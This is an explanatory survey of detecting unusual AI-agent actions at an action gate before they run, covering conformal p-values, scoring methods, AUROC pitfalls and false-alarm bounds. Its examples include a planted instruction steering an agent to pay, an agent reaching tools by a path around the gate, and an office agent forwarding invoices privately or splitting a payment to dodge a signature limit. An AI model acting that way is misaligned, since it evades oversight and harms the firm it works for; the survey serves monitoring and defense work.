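# Detecting out-of-distribution AI agent actions before they run: what existing methods guarantee and what is missing

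## How an action gate works and where a detector of unusual actions fits

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions, such as querying a database, sending an email, paying a bill or rewriting a file. The model decides as it goes which actions to take, how many and in what order. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) note in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the same agent can take different routes through the same task, and that routes range from a handful of steps to thousands, so there is no single behaviour to verify before the agent goes into use. An action gate is a component between the agent and its tools that allows, blocks or escalates each proposed action before it takes effect.

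Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, an older line of work in machine learning, aims to identify inputs that do not come from a stated reference distribution, such as the road scenes from which a car's vision system learned. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) surveys such detectors for road vehicles, robots and other machines that can hurt people. To combine a detector with an action gate, a developer could log what an agent ordinarily does, then have the gate stop any action that departs from the log. The difficulty is knowing beforehand how often the gate would stop an ordinary action.

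### The agent loop and the gate

An office agent might read a firm's mail, pay its suppliers' invoices and edit files on a shared drive. It works in a loop. The agent receives an observation (an email with an invoice attached) and proposes an action (transfer 1,840 euros to the supplier). A tool then executes the action and returns a confirmation, which is the next observation. The whole sequence on one task is a run, also called a trajectory or episode. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) writes a run after $t$ steps as $H_t = (o_0, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_t, o_t)$, where $o_0$ is the user's request, each $a$ is an action and each later $o$ is what that action returned.

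The gate receives a structured request after the agent proposes an action and before the action runs. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), a specification for such gates, defines an action by its tool, operation, parameters, the identities behind it, the context of the session so far and a timestamp. The definition omits the result because the action has not run yet, so any number the gate uses to judge the action has to come from the proposal and the history alone.

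Many agent frameworks already have a place to attach a gate. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes a hook that holds every tool call until a policy decision comes back, and lists production versions for Claude Code, Cursor, LangChain and CrewAI, among others. Because the hook is part of the framework, a planted instruction that persuades the model to request a transfer does not by itself get the transfer past the check. Kaptein and colleagues call this enforced compliance, to distinguish it from voluntary compliance, in which the agent calls the check itself and may skip it. They acknowledge that an agent able to write and run code might still reach a tool by a path that avoids the gate.

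An action gate can allow an action, block it or escalate it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines escalation as suspending the agent until a human, an agent with more authority or an external workflow answers. Errico's specification has five outcomes (allow, deny, modify, step-up and defer), but the three decisions above are enough for most purposes, because modifying amounts to allowing an altered action, and step-up and deferral both hold the action back until further assurance arrives.

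A gate that escalates too often may wear out the human reviewers it relies on, which is the practical reason to want a known rate of false alarms. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic also studied 1,053 paid testers in an artificial environment. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results come from a single vendor's study.

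The timing of the decision matters because some effects of actions cannot be undone. Errico separates an action's output, which returns to the agent, from its effect on the world, which may be reversible (a deletion with recovery), irreversible (a sent email, a bank transfer) or cascading, when it triggers further changes in connected systems. If the office agent reads the customer table and then emails it to an outside address, an alarm one second later helps the investigators, but the data has already been sent. Kaptein and colleagues accept after-the-fact evaluation as a fallback for firms that rent an agent and receive only its logs, but note that it can only record violations, not prevent them.

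Some actions don't need a check before they run. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, but it lets the agent edit files inside the project without a classifier call. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that users can review those edits through version control. By the same reasoning, the office agent's draft edits would be left to later review, and the gate would check payments and outgoing mail before they are sent.

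### Scores, thresholds and false alarms

Suppose the firm has a log of 999 ordinary actions by its office agent. To use the log, the firm needs a score, which is a number that measures how unusual (or, in other designs, how risky) an action looks. The score might combine the amount of a payment, the payee, the hour and the preceding steps, or it might come from a large neural network. Somebody must then set a threshold above which the gate raises an alarm.

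The 999 actions are the calibration set, the examples of known status whose scores set the threshold. They must not be used to train the score, because a model tends to score its own training examples as more typical than new ones. For this reason, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) split their clean data in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, training the score on one part and calibrating on the other.

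A detector tests a null hypothesis, an assumption that is kept unless the detector raises an alarm. For the office agent, the null hypothesis could be that an action comes from the same distribution as the logged actions. A false alarm is an alarm on an action for which the null hypothesis is true, and a miss is a failure to raise an alarm when it is false. Power is the share of actions for which the null hypothesis is false that the detector catches, or one minus the miss rate.

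The gate can raise an alarm whenever a new action scores higher than the tenth-highest score in the log. If the new action is ordinary, and ignoring ties, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 1,000 scores (its own and the 999 in the log). Its rank, counted from the highest score and divided by 1,000, is called a conformal p-value. The alarm sounds only if the new score is in the top ten, so the false-alarm probability is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. An agent that takes 200 ordinary actions a day would produce about two false alarms daily. The strictest useful threshold is the highest score in the log, which gives a false-alarm probability of 0.1%. A firm that wants a lower probability from this method has to log more actions.

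The argument holds for any score, good or bad, as long as the actions are exchangeable. *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors* (2024) defines a sequence as exchangeable when every reordering of it has the same joint probability distribution. If the 1,000 actions are exchangeable and someone shuffles them, no statistical test can tell which one came last. This assumption is reasonable for unrelated invoices in a quiet quarter but doubtful for an agent's actions. If the 999 actions come from 40 runs, many of them are related, as when the agent opens an email because of the previous one or edits the same file ten times in a row. The assumption is also doubtful when the firm's business changes. If it takes on foreign suppliers in January, the December log no longer represents its payments.

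The 1% false-alarm rate also doesn't measure power, the share of unusual actions the detector catches. As Sadhuka and colleagues observe, a rule that never raises an alarm has a false-alarm rate of zero. A score based only on the amount of a transfer also keeps the false-alarm rate at 1%, but it would pass a transfer of the usual size to a thief's account.

### One alarm, different null hypotheses

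Researchers use "false alarm" for different events because they start from different null hypotheses. Bates and colleagues test the null hypothesis that a new point comes from the reference distribution, so a false alarm means flagging a point that does. One of their examples is a financial transaction that an automated system flags as unusual and a person then reviews. Sadhuka and colleagues' null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct final output, so a false alarm means flagging, at any step, a run that would have succeeded. Anthropic reports a false positive rate, the fraction of benign actions that its classifier blocks, and the implied null hypothesis is that the user would permit the action.

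These can differ widely, as the office agent example shows. In the table, the misread amount is small enough to look normal, and the overwritten file does not spoil the final result.

| The gate raises an alarm on | If the null is "ordinary action" | If the null is "successful run" | If the null is "permitted call" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first payment to a new supplier, at the user's request | correct alarm | false alarm | false alarm |
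| A payment to a regular supplier, with the amount misread | false alarm | correct alarm | false alarm |
| Overwriting a colleague's file without asking, a habit already present in the log | false alarm | false alarm | correct alarm |

A bound on how often a detector flags ordinary actions does not bound how often it stops actions the user would have allowed. Suppose 5% of permitted actions are of a new kind, and the detector catches all of them and flags 1% of the other permitted actions. It then stops about 6% of all permitted actions, even though its 1% guarantee for ordinary actions holds. Greater power to detect new actions raises this share, since a detector that missed half of them would stop only about 3.5%.

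The literature on agents sometimes conflates these meanings. *TraceAegis* (2025), an anomaly detector that works from records of tool calls, defines its task as labelling an execution path normal or abnormal, but also describes it as deciding whether the path is benign or abnormal. This treats normal and benign as the same thing, although only one of the two applies in the first and third rows of the table.

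### Rules, classifiers and detectors of departures

A gate can run on fixed rules. Errico's examples include a rule that always denies a command to drop a database, and one that denies email to outside addresses once the session has touched personal data. Such rules can be close to perfect within their scope. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a single rule, that no tool call may write data before a successful verification. With the rule, none of 467 write calls got through early, compared with 4.3% for the same agent without it. The agent also completed about as many tasks as before (0.490 against 0.462, a difference within the statistical noise). When a program can look up whether a rule's condition is met, there is no false-alarm rate to estimate, but rules only cover conditions that someone has thought of.

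A classifier recognises harm from labelled examples or from a written description. Auto mode uses a classifier of this type. An allowlist first clears the harmless tools, and a language model then checks each remaining call against more than twenty block rules and the user's request. A person takes over after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses a mixed design, in which compiled code checks a proposed write call for violations that can be established from the records, and a judge model answers questions about the policy and the conversation. Deployed classifiers have measured error rates, but these are not guarantees.

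A detector of unusual actions needs only the log of ordinary ones. For example, the office agent might, after a failed upload, create a mailbox rule that forwards all incoming invoices to a private account. Even if no gate rule covered forwarding and no training example showed it, a decent detector would give the action a high score for unusualness because the log contains nothing similar. The distinctive advantage of this approach could be that it flags kinds of actions nobody listed.

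A prompted language model can flag actions that are not on its list. Anthropic's classifier targets actions that are "irreversible, destructive, or aimed outside your environment", and the forwarding rule fits that description well enough. This narrows the detector's advantage, but the classifier still depends on someone having described the harm, if only broadly, whereas the detector needs no such description. Without one, however, the detector cannot tell a dangerous new action from a harmless one, such as using a new supplier.

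Some systems described as anomaly detection for agents also depend on someone having prepared the relevant cases. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) reviews several and finds that TraceAegis requires labelled templates for each scenario, TrajAD requires labelled data, and the rule-based Trajectory Guard cannot go beyond its predefined patterns.

### Five requirements

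For a detector of departures to drive the office agent's gate with a known false-alarm rate, it would have to meet five requirements together.

1. It decides on one action. Some tests compare a whole batch with the log and establish that the batch has shifted, which is of little use when one payment is waiting.
2. It decides before execution. The scores that Sadhuka and colleagues use for step t draw on the observation that follows the action, so an alarm can stop the next action but comes too late for the current one.
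3. It has a stated false-alarm bound: a figure that the operator chooses in advance, with a proof, its assumptions and a named null hypothesis. An error rate measured on last month's traffic is useful evidence about last month's traffic.
4. It works without retraining. The firm may fit a score once and calibrate it, but it should not have to retrain the agent's model, which it often cannot access, or the detector each time the agent takes on a new task. Sadhuka and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model to score an agent's steps takes access to the weights and a correctness label for every action.
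5. Its bound survives the agent's own behaviour. The agent's next proposal depends on its earlier ones and on the gate's replies. When auto mode blocks a call, for instance, the agent receives the denial together with an instruction to find a safer path, and whatever it proposes next is a response to a block. A log from the time before the gate contains no such responses, so the ranking argument behind the 1% no longer applies without further proof.

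## What makes an agent's action out of distribution

An action is out of distribution only relative to a reference distribution. For an agent, there are at least three possible references: the data that trained its underlying model, the ordinary actions logged in one deployment, and the actions that fit the current task. A payment can be common in one of these distributions and absent from another, so a false-alarm rate means little unless the operator specifies which one was used.

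### Three reference distributions

The model's training data is the broadest reference and probably the least useful to a gate. Accounts of invoice fraud, instructions for mailbox rules and complaints about deleted folders are common online, so the training data likely contains something close to any harmful action an office agent could take. A firm that rents a closed model also can't sample that data, so it has no calibration set.

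Cars and robots tend to have the opposite problem, because their training data is narrower than the world they operate in. Hodge and colleagues distinguish the operational design domain, the conditions under which the developer must show that the system is safe, from the part of that domain the model has learned. A rare traffic sign with only a few training images is inside the domain but out of distribution for the model. A Chinese sign is outside the domain for a car built for Europe.

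The 1% false-alarm rate is defined relative to the deployment log. The firm owns this log and can sample from it, but using it as the reference makes "ordinary" mean "has happened in this deployment before".

The current task is the narrowest reference for judging an action. If a user asks an agent to pay the March invoices, thirty transfers are ordinary and a password reset is odd, even if the agent resets passwords every day. But nobody has a large sample of earlier runs of exactly this request, so a score has to measure how well the actions match the request.

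*Trajectory Guard* (2026) offers some evidence for using the task. Its developers first treated a bad run as a plain outlier. They turned each step into a vector with an off-the-shelf text encoder, averaged the vectors and applied standard outlier detectors to the average. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies caught, stayed below 0.70, because averaging dilutes one bad step among many good ones. They then trained the encoder to place a request close to a valid run for it, and scored the mismatch between the two. F1 rose to about 0.82. The comparison is not clean, since the second version also had the benefit of training on matched pairs, and it transferred badly between formats and ignored the order of steps. (The final system is a trained sequence model, although *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* classes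 it as rule-based.)

### Covariate shift and semantic shift

A reference can also go out of date, and which part of it has changed matters for the gate. Let $x$ be the history together with the proposed action, and let $y$ be the correct decision on it, such as permit or refuse. Hodge and colleagues use "covariate shift" to mean that $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, if the firm takes on Polish suppliers, the invoices look different but the rules for paying them stay the same.

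Hodge and colleagues divide semantic shift, which concerns the labels, into label shift and concept shift. In a label shift, $p(y)$ changes while $p(x \mid y)$ stays the same, as when criminals start to target the firm and familiar kinds of forbidden action become more common. In a concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes while $p(x)$ stays the same. For example, the firm might require a second signature on every payment above 5,000 euros from January. The same payments keep coming, but some that the gate used to allow must now be escalated. A detector fitted only to $x$ cannot detect this change, because the distribution of $x$ has not changed.

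Covariate shift is therefore easier to detect than semantic shift, and often less important. *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) notes that researchers disagree about whether detectors should flag covariate shift, since a robust system should be able to handle it. The paper adds that many existing detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift. In the office example, such a detector would hold up the Polish invoices while letting the unsigned payments through.

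*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes sensory anomalies, which corrupt what an agent observes, from semantic anomalies, which change how the environment responds. The paper studies reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward, but the terms also fit the office agent. A badly scanned invoice would be a sensory anomaly. A delete tool that used to move files to a recycle bin and now erases them would be a semantic one. This change is hard for any gate to catch, because the proposed command is the same as yesterday's and only its result differs.

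### Unusual actions and harmful actions

Four cases show how much the verdict depends on the reference.

- The agent makes a first payment to a legitimate supplier that the user has just engaged.
- Every evening the agent empties a temporary folder. One evening it issues the same delete command for the folder that holds the contracts.
- A bill for 44,100 euros would need a second signature. The agent pays it in nine transfers of 4,900 euros, each an ordinary amount to a regular supplier.
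- The bank warns that someone has hijacked a supplier's account. The agent freezes all pending payments, correctly, although it has never done so before.

| Action | Against the model's training data | Against the deployment log | Against the present task |
|---|---|---|---|
| First payment to a new supplier | ordinary | unusual | ordinary |
| Delete command, wrong folder | ordinary | ordinary by command, unusual by folder | unusual |
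| Nine transfers under the limit | ordinary | each ordinary, the series unusual | each ordinary, the series unusual |
| Freezing all payments | ordinary | unusual | debatable |

Whether the delete command counts as out of distribution depends on the score as well as the reference. If the score uses only the tool and the type of command, the action looks like those from any other evening. Including the folder makes the action stand out, but it does the same for every other delete in a new folder.

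The split payment is harder to catch because no single action is wrong. *TrajAD* (2026) trains a detector for whole runs and targets a milder form of this problem, in which each step is plausible but the steps together are wasteful. It notes that existing checks typically verify the final output or filter tool calls in isolation. When its detector finds an anomaly, it halts the run before the next step. But the first of nine transfers looks like any other payment, so some of the money will have left before the series looks strange.

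Whether the freeze fits the task is debatable because it goes against the wording of the user's request to pay invoices but serves the purpose of that request. Even with a perfect measure of fit, somebody would have to decide whether the wording or the purpose counts.

If the deployment log is the reference and the score is computed from the command but not the folder, the cases fall into a two-by-two table. The remaining cell contains the rule that forwards incoming invoices to a private account.

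| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | A regular invoice, paid correctly | The wrong folder deleted; each of the nine transfers |
| **Unusual** | A new supplier paid; all payments frozen | Invoices forwarded to a private account |

A detector that flags departures from past behavior can help only with harmful actions that are new, and it also flags new actions that are harmless. Suppose an agent takes 4,000 actions in a month, of which 80 are new and harmless, 8 are new and harmful, and 12 are harmful but look ordinary. A detector that catches every new action and flags 1% of the rest raises about 127 alarms. Only about 8 of those are for harmful actions, and the detector misses nearly all of the 12 that look ordinary. These figures are invented, but most alarms would still be false wherever harmless new actions outnumber harmful ones, which seems likely in most offices.

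Flehmig and colleagues build their framework around this problem. In their example, an agent guarding against leaks during the filling of a liquid-hydrogen tank receives a pressure reading unlike anything in its training data. The agent correctly treats the reading as a possible sign of a leak and takes a cautious control action. It would be correct to flag the reading as novel but wrong to flag the agent as failing. The framework therefore has two layers. In the first, a separate OOD detector monitors each input stream. When a detector raises an alarm, the second layer shows how the agent is handling the input, for instance by displaying its written reasoning. A human operator then lets the agent continue, interrupts it or switches to a fallback.

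The proposal has not yet been tested experimentally and has two acknowledged weaknesses: a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, and human review is too slow for real-time decisions. Using it to gate actions leaves another gap, because the first-layer detectors monitor inputs, and an agent can take an unusual action in response to an ordinary email.

### How the scores are computed

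Hodge and colleagues divide detectors into filters, which use the monitored model's own features, and wrappers, which are separate algorithms placed around the model. A firm that rents a closed model can usually build only wrappers.

**Classifier confidence and energy.** A classifier computes a number $f_k(x)$, called a logit, for each class $k$ and converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The simplest score is one minus the highest probability, on the theory that a classifier is less sure about unfamiliar inputs. The energy score uses the logits before that conversion:

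$$E(x) = -\log \sum_k e^{f_k(x)}.$$

High energy counts as unusual. Energy and top probability can disagree because converting logits to probabilities discards their overall size. Logits of 2 and 0 give a top probability of 0.88, and so do logits of 12 and 10, but the first pair has an energy of −2.1 and the second has an energy of −12.1.

**Distance to stored examples.** An encoder turns each logged action into a vector $z$, known as an embedding. The score for a new action is its distance to the nearest stored vectors, or the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $z$ lies from the mean $\mu$ of the log in units of the log's own spread $\Sigma$:

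$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$

A payment of 10,000 euros gets a high out-of-distribution score if the logged payments cluster around 500 euros, and a low score if they range from 10 to 50,000 euros.

**Likelihood.** A model of ordinary behaviour assigns each action $a$ a probability given the history $h$, and the score is $-\log p(a \mid h)$. If the action is text, its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities (tokens are the word fragments a language model produces one at a time), so long actions score as unusual unless the developer corrects for length. The agent's own model is a doubtful source for this score because it generated the action, and so probably assigned it a fairly high probability. A small model trained on the firm's log avoids this problem.

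**Reconstruction error** measures how badly a model restores a new example after learning to compress and restore ordinary ones. Flehmig and colleagues describe a version for images that masks part of a picture, has a generative model fill the gap and compares the result with the original. A gate could do the same with a tool call by hiding the payee and checking whether a model trained on the log would fill in the same name. The method fails when the model is so flexible that it also restores unfamiliar examples well.

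A score based on **profiles of sequences** compares a stretch of recent behaviour with summaries of past stretches. DEXTER, a detector for reinforcement learning, computes 794 statistics for each window of observations. Aljaafari and colleagues replaced them with two statistics, the window's average and the similarity of its latest value to the earlier ones. They report about 600 times less computation and accuracy around five percentage points higher than strong baselines. For software agents, the natural thing to profile is the order of tool calls.

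| Score | What it needs | Available with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, energy | Class probabilities; logits for energy | Only if the vendor returns them, or from a classifier the firm trains |
| Distance | Embeddings | Yes, from a separate encoder |
| Likelihood | Token probabilities | Depends on the vendor, or from a model the firm trains |
| Reconstruction error | A model fitted to logged actions | Yes |
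| Tool-call profile | A log of tool calls | Yes |
| Attention patterns | The model's internal attention weights | No |

The last row refers to MindGuard, which uses attention weights (numbers that determine how strongly each part of the text influences the next token) to infer what drove a decision. According to *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, it detects tampered tool descriptions with an average precision of 94–99%, but only where the operator can see inside the model. A closed model is less of an obstacle for the methods in the other rows, because the firm can use its own model to compute a score from the proposed action.

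### A profile built from tool calls

*TraceAegis* describes a detector that needs only a gateway log of each tool call, its input, its output and its place in the order. An algorithm sorts the tools into levels by the order in which past runs used them, then splits each run into short units that follow those levels. For example, if a clinic's triage agent looks up a patient's symptoms and then consults both orthopaedics and psychiatry, the algorithm splits the run into one unit for each department. A language model then condenses similar units into a rule, such as "knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics".

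A new run fails the structural check if it contains a unit that has never occurred before. If every unit is familiar, a language model does a semantic check by comparing the run's details with the rule. A run fails this check if, for example, the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

The developers tested the system on a simulated clinic agent and a simulated purchasing agent, with 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal runs generated for each. With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, the system reached an F1 of 0.965 for the clinic and 0.932 for purchasing. The same language model without the profile scored 0.850 and 0.842. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that the test included 300 normal runs per agent, of which the system wrongly flagged about 10 in the clinic and 21 in purchasing. These false-alarm rates of 3% and 7% were measured on this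 benchmark and don't bound the rate elsewhere. In purchasing, the system caught all 150 abnormal runs of the unseen kind but missed 20 of the 150 whose sequence was familiar.

Both agents follow fixed workflows, which favours this type of detector. An agent that improvises would produce many more harmless units that had never occurred before. New runs can add relationships between tools to the profile but cannot remove old ones, so if a bad run enters the log, the detector will accept that run's pattern from then on. The developers present the system as a way to analyse completed runs. The structural check might work on a partial run before the next call, but the published error rates would not apply to that use.

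### What AUROC measures

Most studies of OOD detectors summarise performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of ordinary cases flagged as the threshold on the detector's score varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

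A gate, however, operates at one threshold, and AUROC averages over all of them. A detector that scores 95% of anomalies above every ordinary action and the other 5% below all of them has an AUROC of 0.95 and can catch 95% of anomalies with no false alarms. A detector that scores 5% of ordinary actions above every anomaly and the rest below all of them has the same AUROC, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% it catches no anomalies.

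Results in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) show the same thing in practice. The paper compares fifteen detectors in six simulated environments, including a lunar lander, several walking robots and the game Breakout. For nearly every detector, the threshold was the 95th percentile of scores from separate clean runs. At that setting, the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.958, and the worst, with 0.630, both raised alarms on 5.0% of clean time steps. When the threshold was instead set to catch 95% of anomalies, the best detector flagged 12.8% of clean steps and the worst 82.9%. For an office agent that takes 200 ordinary actions a day, even the lower rate would mean about 26 false alarms daily.

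AUROC also depends on which ordinary cases the evaluator picks for comparison. Mittag and colleagues introduced a fault, such as a noisy sensor or a stuck actuator, a third of the way through each run. A common method compares scores after the fault with scores before it in the same run. But scores often drift upward in clean runs too, because predictions get worse in later phases. When the researchers assigned a fictitious fault time to clean runs, eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to detect a fault. They therefore compared each score with the score at the same time step in a clean run started from the same random seed. Under this method, one detector's AUROC in their earlier benchmark fell from 0.90 to 0.54, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

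The correction matters for whether a detector should consider the agent's actions. The leading detector learns how a state and an action normally lead to the next state, and the researchers compared it with a variant that leaves out the action. In a pilot with a single trained policy (the rule by which the agent picks its actions) and comparisons within runs, including the action seemed to add 0.09 to the AUROC. With matched time steps and ten policies per environment, the gain was 0.010. Because the matching and the number of policies changed together, it is unclear how much of the drop is due to matching alone.

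The small gain doesn't prove that actions matter little for software agents. The policies in the study were nearly deterministic, so the state already contained most of the information the action could add, and Mittag and colleagues suggest that more varied behaviour might widen the gap. The study also included only faults in the sensors, actuators or environment, not harmful actions chosen by the policy itself, which are what a gate exists to stop.

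The same data are less encouraging for gates, because the best detectors score the transition and so need the state that follows the action. Only two of the fifteen score the proposed action without needing its result. One measures how unfamiliar the state-action pair is, and the other measures how much several predictive models disagree about what will happen next. Both had an AUROC of about 0.86, and at 95% detection both flagged about 35% of clean steps.

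### Limits on what any score can learn

A better score cannot solve every case. According to Flehmig and colleagues, *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang and colleagues, 2022) gives a theoretical result that the distinction between the reference distribution and out-of-distribution cases is unlearnable when the two overlap. Broadly, a task is learnable if a method can get arbitrarily close to the best possible detector, given enough training data, whatever the true distributions are.

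A small example shows why overlap prevents this. Suppose half of the logged actions are transfers and half are file edits. One attacker makes only transfers and another makes only file edits, and each attacker's actions look exactly like ordinary ones. A detector's score is its false-alarm rate plus its miss rate, so lower is better. The best rule against the first attacker flags all transfers and the best rule against the second flags all edits, and each scores 0.5. But the log is the same for both attackers, so a detector trained on it must apply one rule to both. If it flags a share $u$ of transfers and a share $v$ of edits, it scores $1 - (u-v)/2$ against the first attacker and $1 + (u-v)/2$ against the second. However many actions are logged, these scores average exactly 1, the same as a detector that never raises an alarm.

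The result limits a detector's power to detect harmful actions but does not affect its false-alarm rate. To miss fewer harmful actions, the firm needs either information from outside the log, such as examples of attacks, or an assumption that harmful actions look different from ordinary ones. That assumption is sometimes reasonable, but it fails for a thief who copies the usual amounts and payment times.

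*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that detectors relying on a classifier trained on in-distribution data use scores that mistake high uncertainty, or a large distance in the classifier's feature space, for being out of distribution. According to the paper's analysis, this mismatch causes irreducible errors and persists even with larger models, more data or training on sample outliers.

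A classifier's confidence can be a poor measure of whether an input is out of distribution. A classifier that sorts the firm's invoices by cost category has low confidence on a restaurant bill that could be travel or entertainment, even though the log is full of such bills. It may classify an invoice as "IT" with high confidence even though the firm has never bought that kind of software. Distance between the classifier's features has a similar weakness. The features need not include information that doesn't help to choose a category, so an invoice on which a fraudster has changed only the bank account may have almost the same features as the genuine one.

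Despite the critique, a flawed score can still be useful. Under the ranking argument, a poor score only reduces power, as long as the actions are exchangeable. Mittag and colleagues also found that all fifteen of their detectors picked up a real signal after the correction for drift, though faults in simulated robots are probably easier to distinguish than a careful fraud. Modeling the ordinary data directly avoids classifiers, but Li and colleagues report that density estimates and generative models have fundamental limitations of their own. A record of past tool calls does at least address whether something has happened before. For the changed bank account, the simplest remedy is for the gate to look up the account number on file for that supplier, which requires no learned score.

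## False-alarm control for a single action

The ranking argument gives the office agent's gate a false-alarm probability of 1%, whatever the quality of the score. But that 1% is an average over all the logs the firm might have collected. The rate with the firm's actual log may be noticeably higher, by an amount that depends mainly on how many actions the log contains.

### The conformal p-value and its proof

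Let $s_1, \ldots, s_n$ be the scores of the logged actions, with high scores meaning unusual, and let $s_{n+1}$ be the score of the new action. The conformal p-value of the new action is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i \le n : s_i \ge s_{n+1}\}}{n+1}.$$

The numerator counts the logged scores at least as high as the new one, plus one for the new action itself. If four of the 999 logged actions score at least as high as the new action, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.5%. A gate with a false-alarm target of $\alpha$ raises an alarm when $p \le \alpha$. With 999 logged actions and a target of 1%, it raises an alarm when the new score is among the top ten of 1,000, which is the same rule as before.

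If an ordinary new action is exchangeable with the logged ones, it has $p \le \alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. To prove this, we pool the new score with the $n$ logged scores and let $k$ be the largest whole number not above $\alpha(n+1)$, which is 10 in the example. The gate raises an alarm when at most $k$ scores in the pool, including the new one, are at least as high as the new one. At most $k$ scores in the pool can meet this condition, because all that meet it are at least as high as the lowest one that does, and at most $k$ scores are that high. Under exchangeability, each of the $n+1$ scores is equally likely to meet the condition. These probabilities add up to the expected number of scores that meet it, which is at most $k$, so each probability is at most $k/(n+1) \le \alpha$, or 10/1,000 for the office agent.

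The false-alarm bound holds even when scores are tied, but ties reduce the detector's power. Suppose the score is so coarse that 30 logged actions share the highest possible value. A new action with that value has a p-value of 31/1,000, so a gate with a 1% threshold never raises an alarm and can't detect any out-of-distribution action.

Adding one to the numerator makes the smallest possible p-value $1/(n+1)$. Without it, an action that scored higher than every action in the log would have a p-value of zero, which 999 examples cannot justify. Bates and colleagues describe the $1/(n+1)$ minimum as a limitation of the method, or perhaps a strength. A statistical model of ordinary actions could produce far smaller p-values, but they would be correct only if the model were correct.

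The proof covers one new action. Further problems arise when the same log is used for many decisions, or when the agent changes its behaviour in response to the gate.

### Thresholds set on a test set

Studies of OOD detectors usually set the threshold differently. Researchers choose the threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of the ordinary examples in a test set, then report the share of unusual examples it catches at that threshold. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) does this in its main comparisons. The false-alarm rate on the test set is then 5% by construction, but this is only an estimate of the rate on new examples.

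With a small test set, the estimated false-alarm rate can be inaccurate. If a detector accepts 19 of 20 ordinary examples, the threshold may be as low as the second-highest score, and a new ordinary example exceeds that with probability 2/21, or 9.5%. At the same 95% acceptance rate, this probability falls to 5.9% with 100 examples and 5.01% with 10,000. A researcher with a large held-out set therefore loses little by skipping the p-value, provided that nobody has used the set to choose between scoring methods.

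Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, measured how much the false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets. They divided about 530,000 spare images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, into 53 sets of 10,000. On each set they chose a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate, then measured the actual rate on the remaining images. The spread of the 53 rates around 10% closely matched theory, which predicts a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

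The same paper proposes correcting benchmark results so that, with a chosen confidence, they do not understate false alarms. On OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for image classifiers, a correction at 99% confidence lowered the AUROC of most detectors by one to two points. This drop is modest, but the leading detectors on such benchmarks often differ by less than a point. The corrections were larger on ADBench, an anomaly detection benchmark whose test sets are generally much smaller.

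These studies also define "true positive rate" differently. *iDECODe* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2022) counts ordinary examples as positives, so a true positive rate of 90% means that the detector accepts 90% of ordinary examples. Novello and colleagues count out-of-distribution examples as positives, so a true positive rate of 95% means that the detector catches 95% of out-of-distribution examples. This figure does not determine the false-alarm rate.

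### The false-alarm rate for one particular log

The 1% bound is marginal, meaning it averages over the draws of both the log and the new action. Suppose many firms run identical agents and each collects its own 999 ordinary actions. The average false-alarm rate across the firms is 1%, but each firm sets its threshold from its own log and may keep it for months. While that threshold is in place, the firm's true false-alarm rate is fixed and may be above or below 1%.

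If the logged actions are independent and there are no ties, that true rate follows a Beta(10, 990) distribution. Let $u_i$ be the share of all ordinary actions that would score higher than logged action $i$. Each $u_i$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The gate raises an alarm above the tenth-highest of the 999 logged scores, so its true false-alarm rate is the tenth-smallest $u_i$, which has this Beta distribution. In general, for $n$ logged actions and a threshold at the $k$th-highest score, the distribution is Beta($k$, $n+1-k$), a result that goes back to Vladimir Vovk's work in 2012.

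| Position among possible logs | True false-alarm rate | False alarms per 200 ordinary actions |
|---|---|---|
| Luckiest 5% | below 0.54% | below 1.1 |
| Average | 1.00% | 2.0 |
| Unluckiest 10% | above 1.42% | above 2.8 |
| Unluckiest 5% | above 1.57% | above 3.1 |
| Unluckiest 1% | above 1.87% | above 3.7 |

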